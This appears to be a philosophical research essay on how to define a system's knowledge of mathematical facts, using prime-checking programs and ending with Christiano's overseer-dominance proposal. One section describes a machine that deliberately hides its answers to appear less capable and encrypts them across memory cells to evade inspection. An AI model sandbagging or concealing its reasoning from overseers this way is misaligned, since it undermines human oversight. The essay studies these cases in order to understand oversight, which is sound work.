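| Always "prime" | 167 | 0 |

Trial division looks for a prime that divides n. Every composite number below 1,000 has a prime factor no larger than 31, so ten odd primes are enough to settle any case in this range.

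Mutual information is a better guide here than the number of correct replies. The program that always answers "composite" is right about two-thirds of the time, but its reply carries no information about n. The program that checks the last digit is right only 53% of the time, but its reply does carry information about n, since 99 of the 100 numbers it calls composite are composite.

The Fermat test relies on Pierre de Fermat's theorem that if n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For example, 2⁶ = 64 leaves 1 when divided by 7. But 2⁸ = 256 leaves 4 when divided by 9, so 9 can't be prime. The test classifies n as prime whenever the remainder is 1, which is sometimes a mistake. The number 341 is 11 × 31, so it isn't prime, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, and therefore so does 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴.

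In this range, the test is wrong only on 341, 561 and 645. An output of "composite" leaves no uncertainty. The test outputs "prime" for 170 numbers, three of them composite, so that output leaves about 0.128 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 170/499 × 0.128, or about 0.04 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.88 bits.

Dretske's requirement of certainty also applies again, because the probability that n is prime is no longer always 0 or 1 before the reply. It becomes 0 after the reply "composite" and 167/170, or about 0.98, after the reply "prime". By his standard, the test can carry the information that 9 is composite but never that 7 is prime.

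The program that reverses every reply is always wrong but still has all the information, like the computer that wrote down the next position. As before, we can exclude the program only if we know which of the machine's states means "prime".

We also have to decide which part of the machine counts as its reply. A program that prints n back has the full 0.92 bits, as does a rock with n chalked on it, because n determines whether n is prime. If S were the system's whole state, anything that had received the question would count as knowing the answer, just as the computer that had stored a product already had all the information about its factors. Restricting S to a single yes-or-no reply avoids this, but it requires us to specify in advance where to look and what form the answer will take.

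### Which questions to include

The result depends on the numbers we choose, even though the test stays the same. Suppose the ensemble contains only the 167 primes and 341, 561 and 645. F still varies, with an entropy of about 0.128 bits, but the Fermat test outputs "prime" every time. The mutual information between its output and F falls to 0, as it would for a program that always outputs "prime". If we instead remove those three numbers from the original range, the test does exactly as well as trial division.

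A stored list of the odd primes below 1,000 has a similar weakness. A program that outputs "prime" for numbers on the list and "composite" for all others has the full 0.92 bits of mutual information on the original range. On the odd numbers from 1,001 to 1,999 it always outputs "composite", so it has none, while trial division would still get every answer right.

Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the generality problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window. The process that produces her belief belongs to several types: vision, judging trees by the shape of their leaves, and identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. These types differ in reliability,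 since leaf shape is a good guide to species but people can't usually see through solid obstructions. Reliabilism doesn't determine whether her belief is justified until somebody chooses one of the types.

The narrowest type would include only processes that share every causal feature of Smith's, from the experience to the belief. Conee and Feldman point out that all the processes of such a type normally lead to the same belief. If that belief is a necessary truth, the process is perfectly reliable, however foolish it is. This is the problem of constant facts again. Any program that says "prime" has a perfect record on an ensemble that contains only the question about 113327, so we need a reason to include other questions and a reason for choosing which ones.

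According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), James Beebe proposed that the relevant type is an information-processing algorithm, restricted to the broadest class of cases that no statistically relevant factor divides further. Dutant and Olsson objected that this may make reliability the same as truth. For example, whether n is one of 341, 561 and 645 is certainly relevant to the Fermat test's success, so Beebe's proposal puts those numbers in a separate class. The test is then always right about the rest and always wrong about those three, so calling one of its replies reliable adds nothing to calling it true.

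Jack Lyons's version uses the complete algorithm and the parameters that affect how it runs, such as the lighting conditions for vision. This seems well suited to computers, which have definite programs. But a program's code doesn't determine how often each input will occur, and mutual information depends on those frequencies. Lyons's version also requires knowing the algorithm, and whoever examines the shipping container in Flint's problem does not yet know which processes in it are computations.

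Goldman replies that people judge processes reliable without being able to specify them. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique works without describing it in detail. That is true, but her success rate is measured over a particular set of shots, and we have no such set for a machine if we don't know what questions it will face.

### Errors the same method could have made

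The requirement that beliefs be safe leads to the same choice. Anyone who believes a theorem meets this requirement if we consider only that belief. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, describe Sam, whose calculator has a damaged circuit and gives the result "prime" for every number. Sam picks 131,071 at random and believes the calculator's result, which is correct. His belief could not have been false, but he doesn't seem to know that the number is prime.

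Timothy Williamson replies to such cases that the method could just as easily have led to a false belief about something else. If Sam had typed in 131,073, which is 3 × 43,691, he would have believed that it was prime too. Williamson varies the question in the same way as the ensemble of odd numbers does, and on that ensemble Sam's calculator has 0 bits.

Testing a system on many questions also helps with some facts that are constant without being mathematical. *Global Safety* imagines Fred, who is colour-blind and correctly believes that a frog is green in a place where all the frogs are bound to be green. Testing him on more frogs would not reveal his colour-blindness, but testing him on berries would. The paper also examines how to decide which other beliefs matter. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, counts all the beliefs a person could easily have formed on the same basis.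 The result then depends on how we describe the basis. Suppose Tom has a box of thermometers, only one of which works, and by chance he picks that one. His belief about his temperature is safe if its basis is the reading of this thermometer, but not if its basis is the reading of a thermometer from the box.

Williamson counts beliefs in propositions that are close to the original one, but it is hard to say what makes two mathematical propositions close. We can't define closeness by whether both could have been true in similar circumstances, since a false mathematical proposition could not have been true in any circumstances. *Global Safety* suggests counting beliefs on the subject of the person's inquiry, formed by the same intellectually virtuous method. A person usually has some idea of what she is inquiring into, but for a machine we would have to infer the subject from its behaviour or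 take it from the people who built it.

*Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes that a belief is safe if the person could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. If a mathematician treats a coin as an oracle and accepts Fermat's Last Theorem because the coin lands heads, the belief is unsafe, since the coin could easily have landed tails. But Sam's belief counts as safe if the question is "Is 131,071 prime?", because his calculator would never have displayed "composite". The paper therefore needs a wider question, "Which numbers are prime?", to which Sam's belief is a partial answer. It gives no general rule for choosing the question, though it also offers the more modest defence that safety was only meant to be necessary for knowledge.

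Safety and mutual information treat rare errors differently. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that safety depends on which possibilities are close, not on how probable they are. The Fermat test errs on only 3 of the 499 numbers, which hardly affects its mutual information. But someone who types in 347 and could easily have typed 341 is close to an error, while someone who only tests numbers between 900 and 999 is not. Here safety is more useful for judging a particular occasion, provided we know which numbers the person might have chosen.

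Roland and Cogburn argue that Williamson's reply is still not enough. In their counterexample, Sam's calculator is broken, but a benevolent demon ensures that it displays only correct answers, so the method could not easily have led Sam to any false belief. On the ensemble of odd numbers, the calculator would have the full 0.92 bits. Since something has to work out which answers are correct, it seems natural to credit the knowledge to the calculator and demon together, though this doesn't settle whether Sam shares it. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version of safety also fails for necessary truths, and that adding an ability requirement does not fix this.

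### One correct entry

Suppose the only text on a slip of paper is "997: prime". If we count a missing entry as a third possible reply, the slip has about 0.003 bits of mutual information with F over the 499 odd numbers. Yet for someone who only wants to know whether 997 is prime, the slip is as useful as trial division.

We also can't learn how the entry got there by asking more questions. A clerk might have divided 997 by every prime up to 31, or she might have tossed a coin and written "prime" because it landed heads. The slip would be the same in both cases, so we would get the same answer to every question we used it to answer. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to test the clerk on another number. Given 999, which is 27 × 37, a clerk who checks by division would write "composite", while one who tosses a coin could write either word.

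This makes the slip's knowledge depend on its history, much as a printed map's accuracy depends on the surveyor. That seems reasonable for slips of paper, but it doesn't help with Thompson's inscribed rock from outer space, since nobody could test whoever made the inscription. It also doesn't help if the process could only have produced one answer. *Against global method safety* makes this objection to the philosophers' version of the repair, arguing that a belief can be knowledge even when it is the only possible outcome of the method that produced it.

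Some facts have no obvious family of similar questions. The Riemann hypothesis is the unproved conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple exceptions, lie on a particular line. We could ask of each zero whether it lies on the line, but the answer is "yes" for every zero that mathematicians have checked, so F would be constant over these questions. A program that calculates each zero's position and a program that always outputs "yes" would both have 0 bits of mutual information with F.

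We could instead test a system on a large collection of mathematical conjectures. Doing well might show that the system is good at mathematics, but it could still know nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. Conversely, a book containing only a correct proof of the hypothesis would do badly on the collection. duck_master tentatively guessed that a rock knows whether the hypothesis is true only if somebody has inscribed a proof on it. This fits the intuition that a proof can contain knowledge of one fact without any ability to answer questions about others.

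### Asking and betting

duck_master accepts mutual information as the definition of knowledge about the physical world but uses a different one for abstract facts. An agent knows such a fact if it states the fact when suitably asked, or would bet on it at very high odds. duck_master would bet on 1 + 1 = 2 at perhaps 40 to 1. For the Riemann hypothesis, duck_master offered made-up figures of 70% that it is true, 20% that it is false and 10% that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle it. None of these is high enough to count as knowledge.

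Asking and betting let us consider one fact at a time, but they are informative only when we use many questions. A program that replies "7,764,941,184" to every question would correctly answer 384,384 × 20,201, and we would have to ask for another product to notice the problem. Similarly, a program that bets at 40 to 1 on every statement would do well on 1 + 1 = 2.

One can score a bettor on each question with a penalty of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability she gave to the correct answer. Suppose she must bet on whether each odd number from 3 to 999 is prime. If she knows only the proportion of primes and uses it as her probability every time, her average penalty is 0.92 bits per question. If she also sees the Fermat test's replies, she can reduce this to 0.04 bits by giving "prime" a probability of 167/170 whenever the test replies "prime". The reduction of 0.88 bits equals the test's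 mutual information. The two quantities are always equal if she makes the best use of the replies.

Unlike mutual information with the whole state, a test by questions can detect the result of a calculation. A computer that has stored the product of two very large primes can name the primes immediately only if it has already factored the product. But the test detects this difference only if it requires a quick answer. duck_master could have multiplied 384,384 by 20,201 with a pencil in a few minutes, and a calculator could give the product at once even if nobody had ever asked for it. Whoever uses the test has to decide how long a system may take and whether working out an answer on request counts as having known it.

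### Listing everything one knows

In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Samuel Alexander replaces the many questions with a single command. He considers an idealised artificial general intelligence, a deterministic machine that understands English, obeys instructions and never tires. The machine knows a sentence of arithmetic if the sentence would eventually appear in its response to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know." EA (Epistemic Arithmetic) is the language of ordinary arithmetic with an added symbol for "I know that". The definition doesn't require a family of similar questions, so it can apply to a single fact such as the primality of 113327.

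Alexander argues that the definition isn't circular, even though the command contains the word "know", because the response depends only on how the machine understands the word. He compares it with defining "blurple" as the colour of whichever card Alice would choose if Bob showed her a red card and a blue one and asked for the blurple one. Alice has never heard the definition, so her choice can't depend on it. Two machines with different ideas of knowledge can therefore satisfy the same definition.

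Alexander explains why it isn't enough to ask a machine "Do you know φ?" Suppose a machine always answers yes or no, and answers yes only to truths. If it answered yes to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, we could find out whether any given computer program eventually stops by asking the machine whether it knows that the program stops. No machine can decide this for every program, so it must answer no to at least one theorem.

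Let φ be such a theorem with the shortest proof. Either φ is an axiom, or it follows in one step from two earlier lines of the proof, ψ and "if ψ then φ". Those lines have shorter proofs, so the machine answers yes to both. It therefore either denies knowing an axiom or fails to take one simple step from statements it claims to know. Alexander thinks an idealised AGI should do neither. A machine that lists theorems instead avoids the problem because it can keep adding them as it finds them and never has to answer no.

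The drawback is that a sentence counts as known however late it appears. A machine that lists every consequence of the axioms will eventually write down the two prime factors of any number used in RSA encryption, so by this definition it knows them from the start. This brings back much of the problem of logical omniscience. We could impose a deadline, but the machine might then miss simple consequences of what it had already listed.

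The definition also depends on the machine understanding the command. A simple program that prints every possible sentence of arithmetic would eventually print that 113327 is prime, and also that it isn't. Alexander's definition doesn't apply to this program, because the program receives the command but doesn't understand it. But to exclude it on physical grounds, we would need a physical account of understanding, which is about as hard to give as an account of knowledge.

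### Answers from an untrusted machine

Alexander proves that his definition agrees with the machine's own idea of what it knows, but the proof assumes that the machine obeys the command. Flint worries about machines that might not obey. To seem less capable, such a machine could leave sentences off its list, just as it could give false answers or deliberately lose bets.

Asking more questions reveals some kinds of dishonesty. We could detect a machine that reversed every answer, because its replies would still have 0.92 bits of mutual information with the truth. But a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then always says "prime" gives replies that have 0 bits of mutual information with the truth, however many numbers we try. Its replies look exactly like those of Sam's broken calculator.

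We could look for the answer inside the machine by taking a single memory cell as S. The whole memory won't do, because it contains n, but each binary digit of n alone reveals very little about whether n is prime. The digit that shows whether n is at least 512, for example, carries about 0.006 bits. If we found a cell with the full 0.92 bits, we would have good evidence that the machine had worked out the answer, whatever its output.

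However, the machine could encrypt its answer and keep the key in a different cell, like the computer with the two chips. We would then have to combine the cells to find the answer. If the machine disguised its answer in more elaborate ways, we would need to allow more elaborate ways of combining cells. But if we allowed every possible combination, one of them would test whether the n stored in memory is prime, and we would find the answer even in a machine that had never calculated it.

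## Asking what the system would have done had the mathematics been different

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano suggests a way to connect a machine's answer with a single mathematical fact, without bringing in other questions. His prime checker C outputs 1 on the input 113327 but "would have" output 0 if the number had been composite, so he concludes that C knows that 113327 is prime. This is the counterfactual form of the causal definition, applied to arithmetic. In a probabilistic version, C knows that the number is probably prime if C would probably have output 0 had it been composite. Both versions rely on logical counterfactuals, claims about what would have been so if a mathematical or logical truth had been false. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make them precise.

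The proposal is attractive because it seems to distinguish between systems that no amount of testing could tell apart. Suppose C uses trial division by every prime up to the square root of its input. A second program does the same, except that its author has stored the output 1 for 113327. The two programs give the same output for every number, so their outputs have the same mutual information with the truth on any set of questions. But if 113327 had been composite, it seems that C would have output 0, while the second program would still have output 1.

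The second half of that claim depends on where the stored 1 came from. If the author tried all the possible factors first, she would have stored a 0 had she found a factor, so the stored answer depends on the fact through her. For simplicity, suppose she tossed a coin instead.

### Supposing that 7 divides 113327

To work out what C would have done if 113327 were composite, we have to suppose that it has a particular factor. A composite number of this size has a prime factor below 337, because 337² = 113569 exceeds 113327. C tries all 67 of these primes. Suppose that 7 is a factor. In fact 7 × 16189 = 113323, so 113327 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. If 7 divided 113327 and the rest of arithmetic stayed the same, 7 would also divide the difference between 113327 and 113323, which is 4. It would then divide 2 × 4 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1, and therefore every whole number. C would output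 0 on 113327, but also on every prime above 49, since it tries 7 on all of them.

Presumably we want to suppose that 113327 is composite without making nearly every other number composite too, so we have to give up one of the steps, such as the rule that 7 divides the difference between any two of its multiples, or the fact that 7 × 16189 is 113323. The supposition doesn't determine which step to give up, or whether to start with 7 rather than one of the other 66 primes.

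For some programs, the result depends on which prime we suppose to be a factor. Two examples are a version of C that tries only the 25 primes below 100 and the Fermat test. Because 113327 is prime, 2¹¹³³²⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it, and the Fermat test gives the right answer. Suppose that 7 had been a factor of 113327 and the remainder had still been 1. Then 113327 would divide 2¹¹³³²⁶ − 1, and so would 7. But 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so 2¹¹³³²⁶ = (2³)³⁷⁷⁷⁵ × 2 leaves a remainder of 2, and 7 does not divide 2¹¹³³²⁶ − 1. The remainder would therefore have had to change, and the test would have classified 113327 as composite.

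If we suppose instead that 3 is a factor, this argument fails. Every even power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 does divide 2¹¹³³²⁶ − 1, and the Fermat test could have given the same result as before. The outputs under three different suppositions are as follows, with 1 for "prime" and 0 for "composite":

| Supposed factor | C | Cheaper version of C | Stored answer | Fermat test |
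|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 is possible |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One could avoid choosing a factor by giving each a probability, which may be what Christiano's "probably" requires. But the probability that the program would have output 0 then depends on which other numbers we compare with 113327, so we again have to choose an ensemble of questions. The version of C that checks only for factors below 100 misses about 4% of composite numbers of roughly this size, which gives a probability of about 96% that it would have output 0 had 113327 been composite. If we compare 113327 only with odd composites, the program misses about 8% and the probability is about 92%. If we compare it only with composites that, like 113327, have no factor below 100, the program misses all of them and the probability is 0.

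### Why an ordinary "if" is no help

Mathematicians mostly use the material conditional, on which "if P, then Q" means that either P is false or Q is true. Trying the 67 primes as divisors proves that "113327 is composite" is false, so every conditional that begins "if 113327 is composite" is provable. "If 113327 is composite, C outputs 0" and "If 113327 is composite, C outputs 1" are therefore both theorems, and the same two theorems hold for the program with the stored answer.

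A general statement can distinguish C from the Fermat test, but not from the program with the stored answer. It is a theorem that C outputs 0 on every composite number, whereas the Fermat test gives the wrong answer for the composite number 341. But the corresponding statement about the program with the stored answer is also a theorem, since 113327 is not composite. The two theorems differ only in how one proves them. The proof for C needs only the facts that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root and that C tries all of these. For the other program, the proof must also show that 113327 is prime. This difference seems close to what Christiano has in mind, but the material conditional can't express it, because its truth depends only on whether P and Q are true.

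### Impossible worlds

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Vacuists, who include Lewis and Williamson, accept the standard account, on which every counterpossible is true. Their critics rely on examples like one of Nolan's about squaring the circle, the impossible task of constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. It seems false that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, since they would never have heard about it.

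Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend the critics by adding impossible worlds to the standard account. At a possible world, the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of its parts in the usual way. At an impossible world, each sentence has a truth value independent of the others, so "A and B" can be true there although A is false. "If A were so, B would be so" is true if B is true at every world that counts as the same as ours except that A holds. A counterpossible can be false with only two worlds, the actual world and an impossible world, w, where A is true and B is false. If w is the only world we consult when we suppose A, the conditional is false.

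Let A be "113327 is composite". We can describe w so that C outputs 0 in w, which gives Christiano's result, or so that C outputs 1, which gives the opposite. We can do the same for the Fermat test and for the stored answer. This account allows some logical counterfactuals to be true and others false, but it doesn't distinguish between the three programs until we choose which worlds to consult.

Berto and colleagues say that the context of the conversation determines what people hold fixed. Suppose someone is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and answers 11. It seems true that if 5 + 7 were 13 she would have got the sum wrong, and false that she would have got it right. Williamson argues that both claims are true. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more such steps show that 0 would be 1, so someone with 0 right answers would have 1. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument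 has to hold fixed the rule that subtracting 1 from equal numbers leaves equal numbers. To judge that she would have been wrong, we need only hold fixed the question, her answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. One can reply in the same way to the argument that 7 would divide every number.

This reply works better for the sum than for C. We can compare 11 with 13 without knowing how she arrived at 11, but to say what C would have output, we have to follow a calculation whose arithmetic we are changing. If we hold fixed every step C actually carries out, including the remainder of 4, C outputs 1. If we instead hold fixed that C finds a factor whenever there is one, C outputs 0. The second choice gives the result Christiano wants, but it assumes that C is a reliable prime checker, and we were using the counterfactual to find out whether C's output depends on the number being prime.

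Williamson also thinks that some counterpossibles seem false because people follow a rule of thumb, which is to reject "if A were so, B would not be so" once they have accepted "if A were so, B would be so". The rule is sound for possible suppositions but misleads people about impossible ones. On this view, we imagine C finding a factor, accept that it would have output 0, and then wrongly reject the claim that it would have output 1. Berto and colleagues respond that people don't always follow the rule. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". Both sentences seem false if we replace their second halves with "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday".

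They are probably right about how people judge these sentences. But a physical definition of knowledge needs more, because context depends on the speaker's interests, and two people with different interests could be looking at the same machine.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, separate impossible worlds where classical logic fails from those that obey classical logic but violate some other necessity, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50 instead of 79. We can reason about that world in the normal way and conclude that gold would still be a metal. We might lose that conclusion if every impossible world could be as lawless as those of Berto and colleagues.

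This could help with C. "7 divides 113327" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic but not logic alone, so it could be true in a world that obeys classical logic and violates one of the axioms. If C still outputs 0 in that world whenever one of the primes it tries is a factor, it follows logically that C outputs 0 on 113327. But the logic does not settle whether C still works that way in that world. For each supposition, a selection function picks out the worlds to check, and Huang and Wen place few constraints on it. They allow truths that are necessary in our world to fail in the selected worlds, since otherwise we could not suppose that water is something other than H₂O. The fact that C detects every factor is a necessary truth about its code, so it could fail too. In a stronger version of their logic, the function must always select at least one world. This prevents a counterpossible from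 being true merely because no world is selected, but it still leaves open which world to select.

### Changing one node in a graph

Causal interventions avoid some of these difficulties because they change one variable and affect only what lies downstream of it. Functional decision theory, a theory of choice, requires something similar for mathematics. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that an agent should consider what would happen if its decision procedure had each possible output, then choose the output with the best result. If the agent is playing a game against an exact copy of itself, changing the output changes both players' moves, even though neither player physically affects the other. To predict the effects of such a change, the agent needs a graph with nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions and arrows that show what depends on what.

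Suppose we had a graph with a node for "113327 is composite". Setting it to "yes" would not make 7 divide 1, because we would follow arrows rather than draw every logical conclusion. But we have to know where the arrows go. A number is composite because it has factors, so it seems natural to draw arrows to this node from 67 others, each of which records whether a particular prime divides 113327. Setting "composite" to "yes" would leave those 67 nodes at "no", so C would still find no factor and output 1. The 67 nodes would be a common cause of C's output and the "composite" node, as air pressure is of a barometer's reading and a storm. By the strict causal definition, C would therefore not know that 113327 is prime.

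We could reverse the arrows, so that changing "composite" changes at least one of the 67 nodes and C outputs 0. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either direction, since 113327 is composite exactly when one of the 67 primes divides it. We could also intervene directly on the node for 7, but then we are choosing a factor again.

Another option is to use one node for a whole function. C computes the function that gives 1 for every prime and 0 for every composite number. If we change the value of that function at 113327, C's output changes. But the program with the stored answer computes the same function, so its output would change too, and we would have to conclude that it knows as much as C. The Fermat test sometimes makes mistakes, so it computes a different function and would not be affected. If we gave each program its own node, changing the answer to "Is 113327 prime?" would affect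 none of them until we added more arrows.

*Functional Decision Theory* describes discovering these dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and does not settle whether a satisfactory graph is possible. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise concludes that something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed. An agent making a decision at least knows that the node it wants to change is its own output. For C, we also have to connect the output to a fact about numbers, which Christiano's counterfactual was meant to do.

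### Small changes to arithmetic

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) propose a procedure for changing as little arithmetic as possible. They want to explain physical facts by mathematical ones. For example, some North American cicadas have a life cycle of 13 years. Because 13 is prime, they rarely emerge in the same year as predators with shorter cycles, whereas cicadas with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. So it seems that if 2 and 6 had been factors of 13, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles.

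The procedure is to hold fixed a link between numbers and the physical world, here the use of numbers to count years. One then makes the desired change to arithmetic, keeping as much of the rest as one can without contradiction, and works out what must change in the physical world to preserve the link. To give 13 the factors 2 and 6, Baron and colleagues replace multiplication with a function called multiplication*, which gives the same results except that 2 and 6 give 13 instead of 12. A period of 13 years then divides into six periods of two years, so the cicadas coincide with two-year predators and would do better with some other cycle. But if we gave 12 the extra factors 5 and 7, cicadas with a 13-year cycle would be unaffected.

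The corresponding change for C is to make 7 times 16,189 equal 113,327 instead of 113,323. But C may never multiply those two numbers, for example if it uses long division. It would then subtract 70,000, 42,000, 700, 560 and 63 from 113,327, leaving 4. The numbers subtracted are 7 times 10,000, 6,000, 100, 80 and 9, and the change does not affect any of these products, so C would still find a remainder of 4 and output 1. If C instead multiplied 7 by 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reached or passed 113,327, it would get exactly 113,327 at 16,189 and output 0. Two programs that try the same primes would thus differ in whether they know that 113,327 is prime, only because they divide by different methods.

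We could get the expected result for both programs by holding a different link fixed, so that whenever 7 divides a number, the program's test for 7 succeeds. Baron and colleagues make a similar choice. They hold fixed the link between numbers and years, but not the links between numbers and the laws of physics. Otherwise, a change to arithmetic might turn the inverse square law of gravity into an inverse cube law, and there would be no galaxies and no cicadas. They do not try to justify this choice, but assume that the counterfactual about the cicadas is true and work out what must be held fixed to get that result. This is reasonable for their purpose, but we can't do the same with C, because we don't know in advance which programs' outputs depend on the fact. If we hold the link fixed for C but not for the program with the stored answer, we have already decided which of them checks for factors.

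Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the procedure fails even for 13. Under multiplication*, 2 × 3 is still 6 and 2 × 6 is 13, so 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, so (2 × 2) × 3 is 12. The same three numbers have two different products. This is a contradiction only if the product can't depend on how the numbers are grouped, and a defender could say that under multiplication* it can. But that means giving up a basic law of arithmetic, and Kasirzadeh points out that it also means giving up the theorem that every number has only one prime factorisation. She concludes that a supposedly surgical change to 13 soon damages the whole of number theory.

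She also observes that 13 could fail to be prime in other ways. If its only factor were 1, it would not be prime, but a 13-year cycle would protect the cicadas from predators even better, so they would keep it. Kasirzadeh suspects that Baron and colleagues chose their change to arithmetic because it gives the answer they expected. C raises the same problem. If 1 were the only factor of 113327, C would find no prime that divides it and would output 1. Christiano rules this out by supposing that the number is composite, not merely that it isn't prime, but this still leaves open which of the 67 primes would divide it.

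*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that changing a number's factors changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues discuss a related worry, that when we suppose 17 is composite, we are only imagining a different use of the word "17". They reply that the number would keep many of its properties, such as coming between 16 and 18, and that we can stipulate that we mean 17. They add that people can consider what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true or if it were false. One of these is impossible, but it would be odd to say that only in that case are people imagining a change in the meaning of "the Riemann hypothesis".

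### Suppositions that nobody has refuted

Mathematicians can reason about either answer to the Riemann hypothesis without changing the rules of arithmetic, because nobody has refuted either one. This suggests allowing a logical counterfactual only when the reasoner does not yet know that the supposition is false.

Suppose a programmer reads the code of all three programs before she has checked whether 113327 is prime. She knows that a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and she sees that C tries every possible prime factor in that range, so she concludes that C will output 0 if 113327 is composite. She sees that the program with the stored answer will output 1 in either case. She knows that the Fermat test detects most composite numbers but not all, so she concludes that it will probably output 0 if 113327 is composite. These are the results we would expect,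 including Christiano's "probably", and she gets them without choosing a factor or altering any arithmetic. Her conclusion about C doesn't depend on how C divides, as long as it divides correctly.

This approach works better than the others, but it makes it hard for anyone who knows that 113327 is prime to say that C knows it too. To say so, the programmer must assert both that C outputs 1 and that it would have output 0 had the number been composite. Once she runs C and sees the 1, she can infer that 113327 is prime. She may then no longer suppose that it is composite, so she can't assert both claims at once. She could report what she was entitled to say before she ran the program, but a colleague who has known for years that 113327 is prime would have to pretend to have forgotten it, along with anything that would let them quickly work it out again, such as a table of remainders.

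Kasirzadeh briefly considers counting anything an agent regards as possible as a possibility, but objects that the same counterfactual could then be true for one person, false for another and indeterminate for a third. She is writing about scientific explanation, but the objection also applies to knowledge, because C seems to know that 113327 is prime however much arithmetic its observers have done. The approach also defines what C knows in terms of what the programmer knows. To avoid circularity, we would have to describe the programmer's knowledge in some other way, such as by listing the statements she has proved so far.

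### Dominating every reasonable ascription

Christiano avoids having to settle what C knows by wanting an overseer that is better informed than C under any reasonable procedure for ascribing beliefs to C. Reasoning about logical counterfactuals is one such procedure. One can also apply a procedure to a single part of C, so if a machine works out whether each number is prime but always prints "prime", the overseer has to match the answer inside the machine as well as the printed one.

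To be better informed cannot mean being more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly become less accurate about something else. Christiano instead defines the comparison from the point of view of a third party, whom we can call the evaluator. Let 𝔼 stand for the evaluator's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's, and 𝔼² for the expectations that some procedure ascribes to C. The overseer dominates C if

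𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ. Here Φ is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "The overseer's estimate of X is 0.2 and C's is 1." The left side is the evaluator's estimate of X after she has received this information, and the right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, she trusts the overseer's estimate, and learning what C believes never gives her a reason to depart from it. Christiano restricts Φ to properties that are simple to define and that satisfy a continuity condition, which is meant to prevent paradoxes when X is itself about the beliefs.

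Let X be 1 if 113327 is prime and 0 if it is composite. About 17% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so an evaluator and an overseer who have noticed only that 113327 is odd might both estimate X at 0.17. The evaluator knows that C is a correct prime checker. When she learns that C's estimate is 1, her own rises to 1 while the overseer's is still 0.17, so the overseer doesn't dominate C. It can do so only by finding out what C has found out. If C is instead the Fermat test, her estimate rises to more than 0.99, and the overseer again can't dominate C without this information.

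If C is instead the program whose author stored a 1 after tossing a coin, we can still ascribe to it the belief that 113327 is prime, but learning of this belief leaves the evaluator's estimate at 0.17. The belief gives her no reason to depart from the overseer's estimate, even though the stored answer is correct and the overseer is unsure. As Christiano says, an evaluator may trust one computation and not another with the same outputs if the first worked out the result and the second has it built in.

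This is why he can ascribe beliefs freely. A commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that one may ascribe these beliefs to it, or even arbitrary ones about which operations will please God, because a program becomes harder to dominate only through work that makes its beliefs accurate.

The result depends on the evaluator being uncertain about the arithmetic. If she already knows that 113327 is prime, the left side is 1 whatever she learns about C, so the overseer must also be certain that the number is prime, even if C is a rock. Another commenter raised the same difficulty about a random number that the evaluator has just thought of, which the overseer could not know. Christiano agreed that the overseer has to know every fact that the evaluator knows, and would prefer a definition without this requirement. If the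 evaluator knew all of mathematics, no calculation by C could affect whether the overseer dominated C.

The other weak point is the word "reasonable", which Christiano calls the biggest source of informality in his definition. His guiding idea is that the ascription itself should not do the "hard work". Suppose that a procedure finds the product of two large primes in a computer's memory, factors it, and then ascribes knowledge of the primes to the computer. This procedure isn't reasonable, because it did the factoring itself. A way of combining memory cells is also unreasonable if it amounts to testing whether the number they store is prime.

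This idea also seems to distinguish C from the stored answer. To conclude from C's output that 113327 is prime, one needs a proof that C works, and that proof is equally short for any size of input. To conclude it from the stored 1, one has to divide by the 67 primes oneself. However, this is hard to turn into a rule. Christiano does not intend ascription procedures to be efficient enough to use in practice, so he can't simply exclude the slow ones.

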